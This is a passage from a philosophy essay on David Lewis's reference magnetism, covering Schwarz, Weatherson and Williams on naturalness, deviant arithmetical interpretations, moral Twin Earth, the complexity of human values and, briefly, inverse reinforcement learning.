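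In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that these letters fit his reading too. Lewis did think that naturalness affects what words mean, by affecting the thoughts behind them. In the next line of the 1988 letter, Lewis wondered how much farther he could go while following Putnam in ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language.

Schwarz also argues that the two theories don't combine well. He imagines people who speak a small part of English and have misleading evidence that birds breathe fire. By convention, their sentence "All birds breathe fire" is true only if all birds breathe fire, so it is false. But magnetised global descriptivism favours interpretations that make accepted sentences true, and only birds have the fairly natural property of using air sacs to breathe. If "breathe fire" referred to that property, their whole theory would be true. The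 words would then refer to breathing with air sacs, while the sentence containing them was about breathing fire. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride answer that only referents that agree with the conventional truth conditions are candidates, which excludes the air-sac property. Schwarz accepts that this view is coherent, but not that it is the view in *Putnam's Paradox*. There, naturalness was supposed to make some accepted sentences false that would otherwise have been true. If conventions have already settled which sentences are true, naturalness can only decide between interpretations that agree on this.

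Schwarz admits that a footnote Lewis published in 1993 counts against his reading. The footnote describes some things as by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought", and it cites *Putnam's Paradox*. Schwarz had earlier written, wrongly, that it was only about thought. He is 80 to 90 per cent confident in his overall reading, and about 99 per cent sure that Lewis didn't hold the theory he defended in 1984. The second figure seems too high, because Lewis still described a very similar theory as his own in 1988. But none of this evidence shows that Lewis thought naturalness directly affects what words refer to, rather than affecting it through what people think.

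The dispute affects what naturalness has to do. If Schwarz is right, the swap of Felix and the Moon poses little threat to language, because what a grammar assigns to a single word is only a tool for working out the truth conditions of sentences. A grammar that assigns the Moon to "Felix" is then clumsy rather than false. On this view, naturalness also could not make "Europe" refer to a rectangle, because the people who use the word have no intentions or expectations about a rectangle. On Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's reading, there is a further fact about what "Felix" refers to, and naturalness helps to settle it, so the lengths of definitions matter for every word in the language.

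### Two senses of "natural"

Weatherson takes a position between these. He agrees with Schwarz that naturalness affects language only through thought, but he gives it a larger role in thought. On his reading, Lewis changed his view of what is reasonable when he adopted natural properties in 1983, and the other changes to his theory followed from that. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, charity requires interpreters to treat people as reasonable, and what people believe determines which language they speak.

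Suppose Ana has seen hundreds of green emeralds and says "All emeralds are green". If by "green" she meant grue, she would be claiming that emeralds nobody has examined are blue, and she has no evidence for that. A listener who believed her would be just as unreasonable, since the listener knows she has never come across those emeralds. A charitable interpreter won't attribute such foolishness to either of them without a good reason, so "green" means green. Weatherson concludes that "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb for working out what a word means, but not the true theory. He thinks this also protects Lewis from Williams's objection about mathematical interpretations.

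Weatherson then asks what kind of naturalness this argument needs. Lewis uses one notion of naturalness for several purposes. In metaphysics, natural properties make things resemble one another and appear in the laws of nature. Weatherson calls naturalness in this sense *M-naturalness*. In epistemology, natural properties are those that people can reasonably extend from observed cases to new ones without first having evidence that this works for the property. He calls this *E-naturalness*. The more E-natural a property is, the less evidence people need to reasonably believe that something has it.

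It seems that a property can be easy to project without being very M-natural, and very M-natural without being easy to project. Green is easy to project from old cases to new ones, but it plays no part in fundamental laws and green things have little else in common. Being an electron is extremely M-natural, yet someone who measured the mass of one electron couldn't reasonably conclude that the others have the same mass unless they already knew that electrons form a natural kind.

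Weatherson gets another argument from Lewis's view that people believe themselves to have properties. To believe that all emeralds are green is to believe oneself to be in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it doesn't make things alike. The same goes for being in a world where all emeralds are grue. If the first belief is much easier to justify than the second, the two properties must differ in E-naturalness. The argument works well against explaining this difference by resemblance or laws, but less well against explaining it by definition length. If grue has a longer definition than green in the language of physics, then being in a world where all emeralds are grue presumably has a longer definition too.

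If Weatherson is right, a theory of content needs an account of how much evidence each belief requires, and no longer needs to define cats and colours in terms of quarks. Everyone needs such an account anyway, because without some difference in E-naturalness the emeralds people have seen would equally support "the next one will be green" and "the next one will be blue". However, Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, points out that nobody has settled how to measure E-naturalness. Until someone does, we have no guarantee that the two kinds of naturalness favour the same interpretations, and so no reason to trust the rule of thumb.

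Drobňák also argues that the kind of naturalness matters even when both kinds give the same results. Philosophers such as Sider use Lewis's theory against people who deny that there is a fact about which of several candidates a word means. On the metaphysical reading, Sider has to show that one candidate matches the structure of the world better than the others, while on the epistemic reading he has to show that the beliefs it attributes to speakers require less evidence. An argument for one of these claims may give no support to the other.

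The epistemic reading also leaves open what makes a property E-natural. Weatherson thinks that Lewis accepted some basic facts about what is reasonable, but he mentions other possibilities, including that E-naturalness depends on how people actually project properties. Lewis couldn't have accepted that, because to project green rather than grue is to form beliefs about green things, and the original question was what those beliefs are about. The proposal gives no answer to a sceptic who says that people have been projecting grue all along. Lewis warns against a similar mistake when he denies that properties are natural because people think about them. Basic facts about what is reasonable would avoid this circularity, but a philosopher who finds elite classes of things "spooky", as Putnam did, is unlikely to find those facts any easier to accept.

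## When the deviant interpretation is shorter

Lewis's answer to Putnam works only if the ordinary interpretation of a language has shorter definitions than its deviant rivals. Permuted interpretations usually have longer definitions because they swap objects, which Henkin's method doesn't do. In the published version of *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), Williams argues that Henkin's method can produce an interpretation in which people's words refer to numbers and the definitions are shorter than the ordinary ones.

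### A list of numbers

Williams takes a community's total theory to consist of its platitudes, the sentences its members find too obvious to question. He assumes that these sentences could all be true even if there were only finitely many things. Many English speakers presumably believe there are infinitely many numbers, but we can consider a community that has no opinion about this.

Suppose this community's theory could be true if there were exactly 1,000 things. Henkin's method then gives the theory a model with 1,000 members. The members can be anything, so we can use the numbers from 0 to 999. The result is an *arithmetical interpretation* of the language.

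"Felix" might now refer to 17, and "purrs" might apply to 17, 40 and 212. These three numbers have nothing in common, but we can still define the class by listing its members: *x* = 17 or *x* = 40 or *x* = 212. Such a list needs at most 1,000 clauses. If the language has 300 one-place predicates, their lists have at most 300,000 clauses in total. A two-place predicate such as "loves" needs a list of pairs, which could have a million clauses but is still finite.

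The ordinary and arithmetical interpretations both make every accepted sentence true, so they have the same misfit in the scoring formula. The one with the shorter definitions therefore scores better, however little weight we give to length. If we count each clause as one symbol for simplicity, the arithmetical definitions total at most 300,000 symbols, and the ordinary interpretation scores worse if its 300 definitions average more than 1,000 symbols. It may score worse even at a lower average, because some arithmetical definitions can be shortened. When a predicate applies to more than half of the numbers, for example, we can list the exceptions and put "not" in front.

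### Adding layers of matter

Lewis expects to find the perfectly natural properties only at the lowest level of physics. Suppose that in our world this is the level of quarks. There could presumably be a world just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. The perfectly natural properties there belong to the smaller particles, so a definition of "cat" must also define quarks. This makes the definition longer, although no one could notice any difference in the cats. We can imagine worlds with more and more layers below that one, without limit.

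People in all these worlds find the same sentences obvious. The arithmetical interpretation fits those sentences in every world, and its lists stay the same length because they don't mention matter. Suppose that the ordinary definitions average 200 symbols when quarks are the lowest layer, and that each new layer makes them three times as long:

| Layers below quarks | Average ordinary definition | All 300 ordinary definitions | Lists of numbers, at most |
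|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 540,000 | 300,000 |

With two extra layers, the ordinary interpretation is longer than the deviant one. The starting length and the rate of growth are invented, and a stricter count would change the number of layers needed. If we write the numbers in binary and count every symbol, a clause can take 13 symbols, and the ordinary interpretation is certain to be longer only after four extra layers. But however long the lists are, enough extra layers will make the ordinary interpretation longer.

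Williams calls these worlds *Pythagorean*. He claims only that the arithmetical interpretation beats the ordinary one there, not that it is the correct one. If some third interpretation beats both, it too will be very far from anything the speakers have in mind. This is worse than Putnam's conclusion that nothing makes "cat" refer to cats and not to something else, because in a Pythagorean world something makes it refer to the wrong things.

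The argument also has to cover words like "possibly". People accept that Felix might not have purred, but 17 could not have been missing from a fixed list of numbers that includes it. Williams therefore gives each predicate several lists, one for each of a finite number of possibilities. He then has to assume that the community has no opinion about whether there could have been more than a certain finite number of things.

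### What if our own world is Pythagorean?

Williams draws three unwelcome consequences. One is that facts about physical structure too small for people to detect would settle whether they talk about cats or numbers. Philosophers accept that hidden structure can affect reference. In Putnam's story of Twin Earth, the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and many philosophers agree that "water" refers to that liquid there. But people there still drink the liquid and swim in it. Williams finds no precedent for an extra layer of particles making "water" refer to a class of numbers.

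Our own world might also be Pythagorean. The lists for a real language would be enormous. Speakers accept that there are billions of people, for instance, so the domain would need billions of members. But the ordinary definitions may be enormous too. A human body contains about 10²⁹ quarks, and while a definition of "person" wouldn't have to mention each of them, it would have to cover every arrangement of quarks that counts as a person. Williams sees no reason to think the lists are longer than the definitions.

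The third consequence is the most serious. Even if the ordinary definitions are in fact shorter, nobody knows that they are, so for all anyone knows "cat" refers to numbers. This doubt follows from Lewis's theory together with ordinary ignorance about how many layers of structure matter has, and it requires no evil demon or lifelong dream. Arguing that "cat" obviously refers to cats, and that matter must therefore have few enough layers, doesn't remove the doubt, because nobody can discover the structure of matter by thinking about a word. Lewis rejected Putnam's conclusion because it was unbelievable, and by the same standard he should reject a constraint that leaves open whether anyone has ever talked about a cat.

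### The objections of Bays and Hawthorne

The *Philosophical Review* published two commentaries on Williams's paper, John Hawthorne's *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007) and one by Timothy Bays. Both philosophers had already raised difficulties at a workshop, and Williams answers them in footnotes.

Bays pointed out that the argument uses numbers, of which there are infinitely many, to interpret a theory that allows for only finitely many things. Someone who rejects arithmetic can't use numbers to build the lists, and anyone who accepts it has a theory without a finite model, so the lists can't interpret that person's own language. Williams concedes that people may be unable to apply the argument to their own words. But two people who accept arithmetic can agree that the argument applies to a third person who has no opinion about numbers.

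This is a large concession, because the worst of the three consequences was about our own words. However, the argument may not need a finite domain. In a draft of the paper, Williams mentions, for a different purpose, that a result of Paul Bernays lets us describe Henkin's construction within arithmetic. The construction goes through the sentences of the language one at a time and adds each one that doesn't lead to a contradiction. A sentence leads to a contradiction if a certain proof exists, and logicians can encode proofs as numbers. For a theory with finitely many axioms, a finite formula of arithmetic can therefore specify which numbers each predicate applies to, even if the domain is infinite. The formula doesn't mention matter either, so extra layers won't lengthen it. If arithmetic is part of the base vocabulary, English speakers who believe in infinitely many numbers are no safer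 than the cautious community.

Hawthorne asked whether a world with an extra layer could contain quarks. If being a quark is perfectly natural in our world but not in that one, then a property's naturalness can vary from world to world, which many philosophers would deny. Williams replies that instead of quarks, the other world can have different particles that behave like quarks, and different creatures that behave like humans, so long as the creatures accept the same sentences. That seems to be enough, because the argument is about how long the definitions of *their* words would be.

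### Taking the first model

The deviant interpretation can be much shorter still if we measure its length by the shortest computer program that outputs it, as Kolmogorov complexity does. This version of the argument goes beyond Williams's paper.

With 1,000 numbers and 300 one-place predicates, there are 2^300,000 possible interpretations. Because there are finitely many, we can list them in a fixed order. A program can take the accepted sentences as input and try a domain of one number, then two, and so on. For each domain, it checks the interpretations in order and stops at the first one that makes every sentence true. Each check ends because "something" and "everything" cover only finitely many numbers. If the theory has a finite model, the program will find one.

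Suppose the theory consists of "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". No interpretation whose domain contains only the number 0 makes both sentences true. With a domain of 0 and 1, the program first tries applying "dog" to nothing, which makes the first sentence false. It then tries applying "dog" to 0 alone, which makes both sentences true, and stops.

This program might take a page or two of code, and the same code works for 300 predicates or 30,000. Once the theory is given, "take the first model" describes the whole interpretation in perhaps a few thousand symbols. The lists needed up to 300,000 clauses, and the ordinary interpretation needs definitions of cats, bread and everything else people talk about. So if a score counts only fit and the length of the shortest program, and the accepted sentences don't count toward that length, it may favour an interpretation that does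 nothing except make those sentences true.

Such an interpretation is also unstable. Suppose the speakers later accept "At least two things are dogs". The smallest model now has three members, and if the program tries smaller classes first, it will let "dog" apply to 0 and 1. Learning something about dogs has changed what the speakers' word "dog" refers to.

Banning definitions that mention the accepted sentences or any other words would also exclude good definitions, such as any plausible definition of "noun".

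A better remedy is to count the data a definition uses toward the definition's length, as statisticians do when they follow the principle of *minimum description length*. They add the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data as described with its help, so a hypothesis that has to quote all the data doesn't shorten the total. Lewis's measure has a similar effect. The canonical language has no name for the total theory, so a definition that relied on the theory would have to spell it out. Without abbreviations, the interpretation would have to repeat the theory for each of the 300 predicates. A theory about 300 predicates will surely have more than 1,000 symbols, which makes these definitions longer than the lists.

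We could also penalize running time. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Trying 2^300,000 interpretations would add about 300,000 bits, so the program would be no better than the lists unless a more efficient search found a model much sooner. There are good independent reasons for both penalties, but neither excludes the lists themselves.

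### Defining everything in the same terms

In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, Drobňák (2021) proposes a rule that would also exclude the lists of numbers. He argues that Williams has shown only that the *fit* of the arithmetical interpretation is independent of physics. It doesn't follow that the interpretation has a fixed degree of naturalness, because Lewis measures naturalness by definitions in terms of fundamental properties, which he expects to be physical.

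Williams could reply that some mathematical properties are fundamental too. Drobňák asks how we could compare the two kinds of definition. Suppose the arithmetical interpretation needs 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms and the ordinary one needs 2,500 in physical terms. He compares this to judging a high-jump contest in which officials measure one jump in centimetres and the other in inches. Nobody has given a rate for converting mathematical connectives into physical ones, and he doubts that anyone could give one that wasn't arbitrary. He therefore requires that all candidates have definitions in terms of the same fundamental properties.

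Drobňák is right that Williams deals with this quickly. Williams says in a footnote that the argument works if mathematical words have some finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world, but he doesn't provide one. Still, a rule that excludes interpretations about numbers is hard to apply to people who talk about numbers. The correct interpretation of "17 is prime" is presumably about a number, so the rule needs an exception for arithmetic, and we would have to know which words are arithmetical before interpreting them.

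The rule also doesn't exclude deviant interpretations that use physical objects. Henkin's method works with any objects, so we could use 1,000 particles from the lowest layer of matter. Lewis counts distances in space and time as perfectly natural relations. If one particle has a unique arrangement of others around it, we could identify it by that arrangement and the rest by their distances from it. "Cat" would then apply to scattered particles, and its definition would use the same terms as the ordinary one. Extra layers needn't lengthen this definition, because we can always choose particles from the new lowest layer.

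### Beer in the fridge

Weatherson notes that neither Bays nor Hawthorne questions the theory that Williams attributes to Lewis. On Weatherson's own reading of Lewis, people's words can't refer to Williams's numbers.

Suppose O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels hears this and walks to the fridge. We would normally explain the walk by saying that Daniels wants beer and has just learned where it is. This explanation fails if the sentence was about a complicated class of numbers.

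Lewis's simple model of belief shows why. A truth about numbers holds in every possible world, so learning it doesn't rule out any worlds. Daniels's probabilities then stay the same, and so does the value of walking to the fridge. But Daniels wouldn't have walked there if O'Leary had said nothing. A charitable interpreter will therefore conclude that Daniels learned something about beer.

The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that the walk might itself be a reply about numbers, in some elaborate sign language. Weatherson answers with a case that took more effort. When the mayor of New York announced that the authorities were evacuating Lower Manhattan before a hurricane, Weatherson's family packed up and left with an infant. It would be irrational to go to so much trouble to make a mathematical remark to a mayor who wouldn't see it.

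This reply is convincing for whole sentences, and it works however many layers matter has. But it leaves naturalness with no separate role in the theory of language, as Weatherson accepts. If the "use" of a sentence is only the observable situation in which people say it, then adding naturalness won't exclude the numbers. If "use" includes the sentence's effects on what people believe and do, then naturalness has already helped to settle those beliefs.

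The reply also assumes that beliefs have contents. Jerry Fodor and others think that beliefs are themselves sentences in a *language of thought*, written in the brain. Williams points out that one could apply global descriptivism to this language by treating the mental sentences that a person stably believes as the total theory. Someone who did that couldn't appeal to what Daniels believes about beer, because global descriptivism would then be supposed to explain what those beliefs are about. Williams doesn't claim that Lewis's own account, which starts from conventions, leads to Pythagorean worlds, but he doesn't think it obviously avoids them.

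Even if Weatherson is right about sentences, that doesn't settle whether "Felix" refers to the cat or the Moon. In his 2011 paper, Williams considers leaving this question to the theory of thought too. Suppose that people have a convention of assenting to "That square is red" only when they have a belief whose parts are that very square and redness. Very few permuted interpretations would then fit the convention. But the theory of thought would have to explain how beliefs come to have such parts, and whether they include parts for electrons and for the past tense.

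### Starting from something other than physics

Another way to avoid Pythagorean worlds is to shorten the ordinary definitions. If the definition of "cat" didn't have to begin with the smallest particles, extra layers below the quarks wouldn't lengthen it. In his later papers, Williams considers three ways to shorten the definitions.

The first, which he calls *macronaturalism*, is to count some properties from chemistry, biology and geology as perfectly natural. This has some appeal because these sciences also have laws, causes and objective resemblances. But if psychology counts too, believing and referring may be perfectly natural, and the theory would no longer explain them in other terms. If psychology doesn't count, the theory still needs a definition of teapots in terms of biology and chemistry.

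Macronaturalism also has odd consequences outside the theory of reference. Many of Lewis's followers think perfectly natural properties can occur independently of one another. If being a cat were perfectly natural, there could then be an exact physical copy of a cat that wasn't a cat. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, so if they were perfectly natural, the world itself might be vague, not just the words for it. In 2007 Williams called it "embarrassing, to say the least" that a local problem about meaning should require so much metaphysics.

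The second option is to treat *comparative naturalness* as basic. We would say that being a cat is more natural than being 17, 40 or 212, as green is more natural than grue, without deriving this from the lengths of definitions. This gives the right answer only because we have assumed it. It also brings back the problem of the three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human", because comparisons alone don't give us amounts of naturalness to add up. And Lewis needs perfectly natural properties for other purposes, such as saying when two things are exact duplicates. Williams would rather treat the eligibility of a whole theory as basic, but he doubts that this "will win many friends".

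Williams's third option is parochial eligibility, which measures the length of definitions in a suitably revised version of the interpreter's own language. "Cat" then has a one-word definition whatever cats consist of, which is shorter than a list of hundreds of numbers. This option also deals fairly well with the "first model" trick. "Whatever the first model of their theory assigns to 'cat'" is short in English, and it might be shorter than the correct definition of a word with no simple English translation. But he already removes words about thought and meaning from the base vocabulary to avoid circularity, and without them the definition would have to quote the theory in full.

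The drawback is that an accident of vocabulary can decide which properties the theory favours. For instance, whether "spork" is a reference magnet could depend on whether we start from the English of 1900 or of 2000. The theory also makes weaker predictions. Lewis could say that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass because rest mass is the more natural quantity. If the base vocabulary just contains the word "mass", we learn only that Newton's word referred to mass, not which quantity mass is.

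How much this matters depends on whether reference explains anything. Williams discusses Hartry Field's comparison of reference with valence, the number of bonds an atom of an element can form. A list of the elements with their valences would be a poor account of valence, because valence explains how elements combine and the list doesn't. If what a word refers to likewise explains something about the people who use it, a list of favoured properties is inadequate too. But perhaps only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain what people do. Someone who thinks so could use Weatherson's reply for sentences and an interpreter's list for words. The interpretation in terms of numbers would then lose however many layers matter has, but the properties that physics discovers would no longer help to settle what "cat" refers to.

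## Whether value words have natural referents

Several philosophers have used reference magnetism to explain what words like "good", "right" and "ought" refer to, even though these words seem to have little to do with physics. These philosophers want to explain how people with very different moral views can disagree, rather than mean different things by the same words.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1980s Richard Boyd and David Brink defended a form of *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks about them. Boyd proposed that "good" refers to whichever property causally regulates how people use the word. He compared it to "water", which gets its referent in much the same way. "Water" referred to H₂O long before people knew any chemistry, because H₂O regulated their use of the word.

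In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) test this theory by imagining humans and Martians who both think about morality as carefully as possible. The humans all end up with a consequentialist theory, on which the right act is the one with the best results, while the Martians all end up with a theory on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. A different property regulates each group's use of moral words. In an earlier version, the second community lives on Moral Twin Earth and speaks a language that sounds like English.

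If a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person, someone on Earth might say "That would be right" and someone on Moral Twin Earth might say "That would not be right". If Boyd's theory is correct, both statements can be true, because "right" refers to different properties in the two places. Most philosophers say the same about "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth. They think a chemist here who says "Water is H₂O" and a chemist there who says "Water is not H₂O" don't disagree.

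But the two people talking about the surgeon do seem to disagree. Both use "right" to decide what to do, and Horgan and Timmons think that if the communities met, they would translate each other's moral words and start arguing. They also give the real example of Putnam, who supported public spending on welfare, and his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it violated people's rights. It is hard to believe that the two would have agreed after more reflection, so Boyd's theory may imply that they were talking about different things.

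### One natural property for both communities

Mark van Roojen (2006) and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) replied that "right" has the same referent on Earth and Moral Twin Earth because one candidate is far more natural than the others. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, describes this candidate as a moral "joint in nature".

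Williams explains the reply in *Normative Reference Magnets* with two communities of his own. The people of Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible. The people of Kantopia blame anyone who acts on a principle that they couldn't will everyone to follow. Suppose that Kantopia is right about morality. "Wrong" then has to refer to the Kantian property even in Utilitas, although many of the sentences that people there accept would then be false. If this makes 150 more of them false, the scoring formula requires the Kantian property's definition to be more than 150/λ symbols shorter than the utilitarian property's, where λ is the weight on length. With a weight of 0.1, that is more than 1,500 symbols.

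Lewis's way of measuring length gives no reason to expect this. Defining the Kantian property in terms of particles requires defining a person, a principle and an act of will. Defining failure to maximise pleasure requires covering every physical state that counts as pleasure, perhaps including states of creatures very unlike humans. Both definitions would be enormous, and nobody knows which would be longer.

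Dunaway and McPherson therefore give up measuring naturalness by distance from physics. They count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as a serious science. Van Roojen makes eligibility depend on the discipline, so that the best referents for a biologist's words may differ from those for a physicist's. Laura and François Schroeter object that whether someone is engaged in a discipline seems to depend on what they are thinking about, which a theory of reference is supposed to explain.

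Williams argues that Dunaway and McPherson's proposal counts too many properties as natural. He imagines a community of egoists who think the right act is always the one that best serves the person doing it. Maximising self-interest may well be a basic property in economics or psychology. It would then be just as natural as moral rightness, and it would fit what the egoists say much better, so their word "right" would refer to it. They would then be speaking truly when they called a profitable betrayal right. The same problem arises wherever a community mistakes some other perfectly natural property of actions for rightness.

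*Magnetism and Practical Terms* argues that people who apply "right" to the wrong things still refer to moral rightness if the property that better fits their use isn't elite. But it accepts that they may refer to that property if it is elite and morally relevant. This position is reasonable, but it may not help with Moral Twin Earth. Producing the best results and respecting people's rights both look like morally relevant properties. If both are elite, the two communities could be using "right" to refer to different properties, and so not disagreeing about what is right.

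### Goodness as a simple property

*Non-naturalists* in ethics think that goodness is not the kind of property that science studies. By "natural" they mean roughly "open to scientific study", so a property can be non-natural in their sense and still be perfectly natural in Lewis's. In *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, Suikkanen (2017) calls Lewis's natural properties *elite* to avoid confusing the two senses, and argues that non-naturalists can use reference magnetism too.

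Philosophers who hold that "good" refers to goodness need something like reference magnetism, because the word always has another candidate referent. Complete scientific descriptions of every possible good thing could be joined by "or" into one long disjunction. Most philosophers accept that two things can't differ in how good they are unless they also differ in some other way. If so, the disjunction is true of all good things and nothing else, and every sentence that people accept about good things fits it as well as it fits goodness.

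Suikkanen says that "good" refers to goodness because non-naturalists regard goodness as simple. On their view, nothing more basic makes it up, so it has no long definition that would make it less elite, and it is a good candidate for being perfectly elite. The disjunction of the other properties that good things have is hardly elite at all, because those properties vary so much. For example, a just distribution of the world's resources and Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping are both good but otherwise have very little in common.

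This answer works if goodness is a simple property that makes things alike. But physicists give us a reason to believe in charge that doesn't depend on the word "charge", and it isn't clear that anyone has a comparable reason to believe in simple goodness. Suikkanen claims only that, if reference magnetism is true, non-naturalists are no worse off than their opponents.

Naturalness also can't explain why "good" refers to goodness and not rightness, since non-naturalists think both are simple. Suikkanen relies here on sentences that connect moral words, such as "the best option is the right option" and "rights impose duties". This works only if no two words have exactly the same connections. If "good" and "right" did, we could exchange their referents just as we exchanged Felix and the Moon. Philosophers disagree about whether people accept enough of these sentences to rule out such exchanges.

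### When the magnet overrules what people care about

If reference magnetism works, it can attach a community's moral words to something the community doesn't care about. Suppose the people of Utilitas learn from a perfect theory of reference that "wrong" refers to breaking Kantian rules, even when breaking them would prevent a great deal of suffering. This doesn't obviously give them any reason to stop preventing suffering. They might invent a new word for what they had cared about all along and use that word to make their decisions.

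Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even complete knowledge of what "ought" refers to wouldn't settle what to do. Let "ought*" refer to the property that a rival community uses to guide its actions. Someone might know that we ought to kill one person to save five and that we ought* not to, and still have to decide which property to follow. The principle that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't settle this, because it is also true that we ought* to do what we ought* to do.

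When two communities use the same value word for different properties, the fact that one property is more natural doesn't seem to show that its community is right. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods. The foods one community likes all contain a certain chemical element, so its word happens to pick out the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

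A realist can reply that deciding what to do just is deciding what one ought to do, so no further question remains. Clarke-Doane answers that if this is a claim about a relation between facts and decisions, the rival community has its own version of that relation. If it instead expresses a commitment to do what one ought to do, the facts settle what to do only together with that commitment. This argument is hard to answer, but it shows only that people may have less reason to care what "ought" refers to, not that magnetism gives it the wrong referent.

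### Reference from a concept's role

Williams thinks that people with different moral views are thinking about the same subject because their moral concepts play the same role in their thinking. In his example, Sally blames Harry for cheating in his exams because she judges that it was W, but doesn't blame him for voting tactically because she judges that it was not W. The question is which property W stands for.

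His answer uses a version of Lewis's principle of charity, on which the correct interpretation of Sally is the one that has her responding best to the reasons she has. We still assume that the Kantians are right about morality. If W stood for failing to maximise pleasure, Sally would be blaming people just for that, which isn't a good reason to blame anyone. If W stood for something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving people for personal gain, she would be letting Harry off because he hadn't done that, even though he might have done something else wrong. If W stands for wrongness, she has good reason both to blame people when she does and to refrain when she doesn't.

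This holds even if Sally is a utilitarian who sincerely believes that an act is wrong whenever it fails to maximise pleasure. She then has a false belief about wrongness rather than a true belief about something else. The argument also covers the egoists, if they blame people for what they call wrong. Williams says it works equally well if the concept's role is in deliberation rather than blame, so that judging an act to be wrong makes a person prefer not to do it.

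Natural properties are magnets only for concepts that people use to generalise from observed cases to new ones, as they do with "green", and only if naturalness affects which generalisations are reasonable. Wrongness is a magnet for concepts that guide blame or choice. The length of a property's definition does not affect whether it is a magnet.

The theory doesn't guarantee that everyone shares a referent. Suzy blames people for acts she calls W, but she infers directly from "this fails to maximise pleasure" that "this is W". No interpretation makes both habits reasonable, so Williams concludes that her concept doesn't determinately stand for wrongness. He also assumes that everyone has the same moral reasons whatever their aims. If moral reasons depend on aims, only people who share the relevant aim are guaranteed to share a referent.

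Anyone who hoped that a theory of reference would help to discover what is good faces a further problem, because an interpreter has to know what people deserve blame for before working out what "wrong" refers to. Magnetism at least seemed to offer a method, which was to look for the simplest property that roughly fits what people say.

### A short definition with a few errors

Suppose we try this with 10,000 cases in which a community has judged whether an outcome is good. A long definition with 50,000 symbols agrees with every judgement. A short one with 2,000 symbols, perhaps a version of "produces the most pleasure", disagrees with 3 per cent of them, or 300. Their scores are:

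- long definition: 0 + 50,000λ
- short definition: 300 + 2,000λ

The scores are equal when λ = 300/48,000 = 0.00625, which means that 160 symbols count as much as one false judgement. If the weight on length is any greater, the short definition has the better score.

Whether this is a good result depends on whether the people are wrong about the 300 cases. Weatherson argued in 2003 that a simple, systematic theory can be right even if it conflicts with people's intuitions about some cases. His main example was the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers think has clear counterexamples. Utilitarians often defend their view in a similar way. But if we are trying to define what these people *value*, rather than what is valuable regardless of what they think, it's much harder to believe that they are wrong about 300 of their own values.

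As with the lumps of fool's gold, the tie also depends on how many cases we count. With a million, it would come at a weight of 0.625. Minimum description length, which counts the data as well as the definition, suggests a way to fix the weight. We can correct the short definition by adding a list of its exceptions. When 3 per cent of cases are exceptions, an efficient list takes about

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.194 bits per case

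At four bits per symbol, the long definition takes 48,000 × 4 = 192,000 extra bits. It becomes the better choice only after about 192,000/0.194 ≈ 990,000 cases. With fewer cases, the method selects the short definition even if the long one is exactly right.

All of these calculations treat every error as equally serious, whether it concerns table manners or slavery. If the community cares fifty times as much about each of the 300 cases as about an ordinary one, the tie moves from 0.00625 to 0.3125.

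### Whether human values have a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has argued since 2007 that human values have no short description, a claim now known as the *complexity of value*. He points out that evolution gave people many separate desires, for things like food, friendship, play and beauty, rather than a single desire to have descendants, and that people now value these things for their own sake. He also argues that leaving just one value out of a definition of a good future could ruin the result. If the definition omitted people's dislike of boredom, the best future by that definition might be one wonderful experience repeated forever.

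If Yudkowsky is right, a preference for short definitions is risky because it counts against the accurate definition, which has to be long. The short definition in the example might get 97 per cent of ordinary cases right and still favour that future.

Hedonists reject the claim. They think only pleasure is good in itself, and that people want variety because repeated experiences stop being pleasant. But many people say they would refuse a life of artificial pleasure cut off from the real world, which suggests they value other things too. A hedonist can say these people are mistaken about what is good, but their answers are still evidence about what people value.

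Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a different reason to expect a pattern among good things, in a paper that Suikkanen cites. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be very surprising if the examples had nothing in common. This seems right, but a pattern that people can learn need not be short. People may be born with some of it, and the human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits per letter. That is 1.5 billion symbols in the calculation above. Most of the genome presumably has nothing to do with values, but even a thousandth of it would be thirty times as long as the long definition.

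Someone might also object that a short description is easy to find: "whatever people would want if they knew all the facts and thought carefully". However, this description uses the word "want", so it can't explain what people's desires are about. Like "take the first model of their theory", it is also short only if we don't count the data it relies on, which here is a description of the people. Even if we leave the data out, we still need a way to use what people do and say to work out what they would want.

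## Inferring an agent's preferences by simplicity

Since about 2000, computer scientists have worked on inferring what people want from what they do. In their method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, they look for a *reward function* that would explain a person's choices. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* what they believe is the largest application so far, in which a system learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

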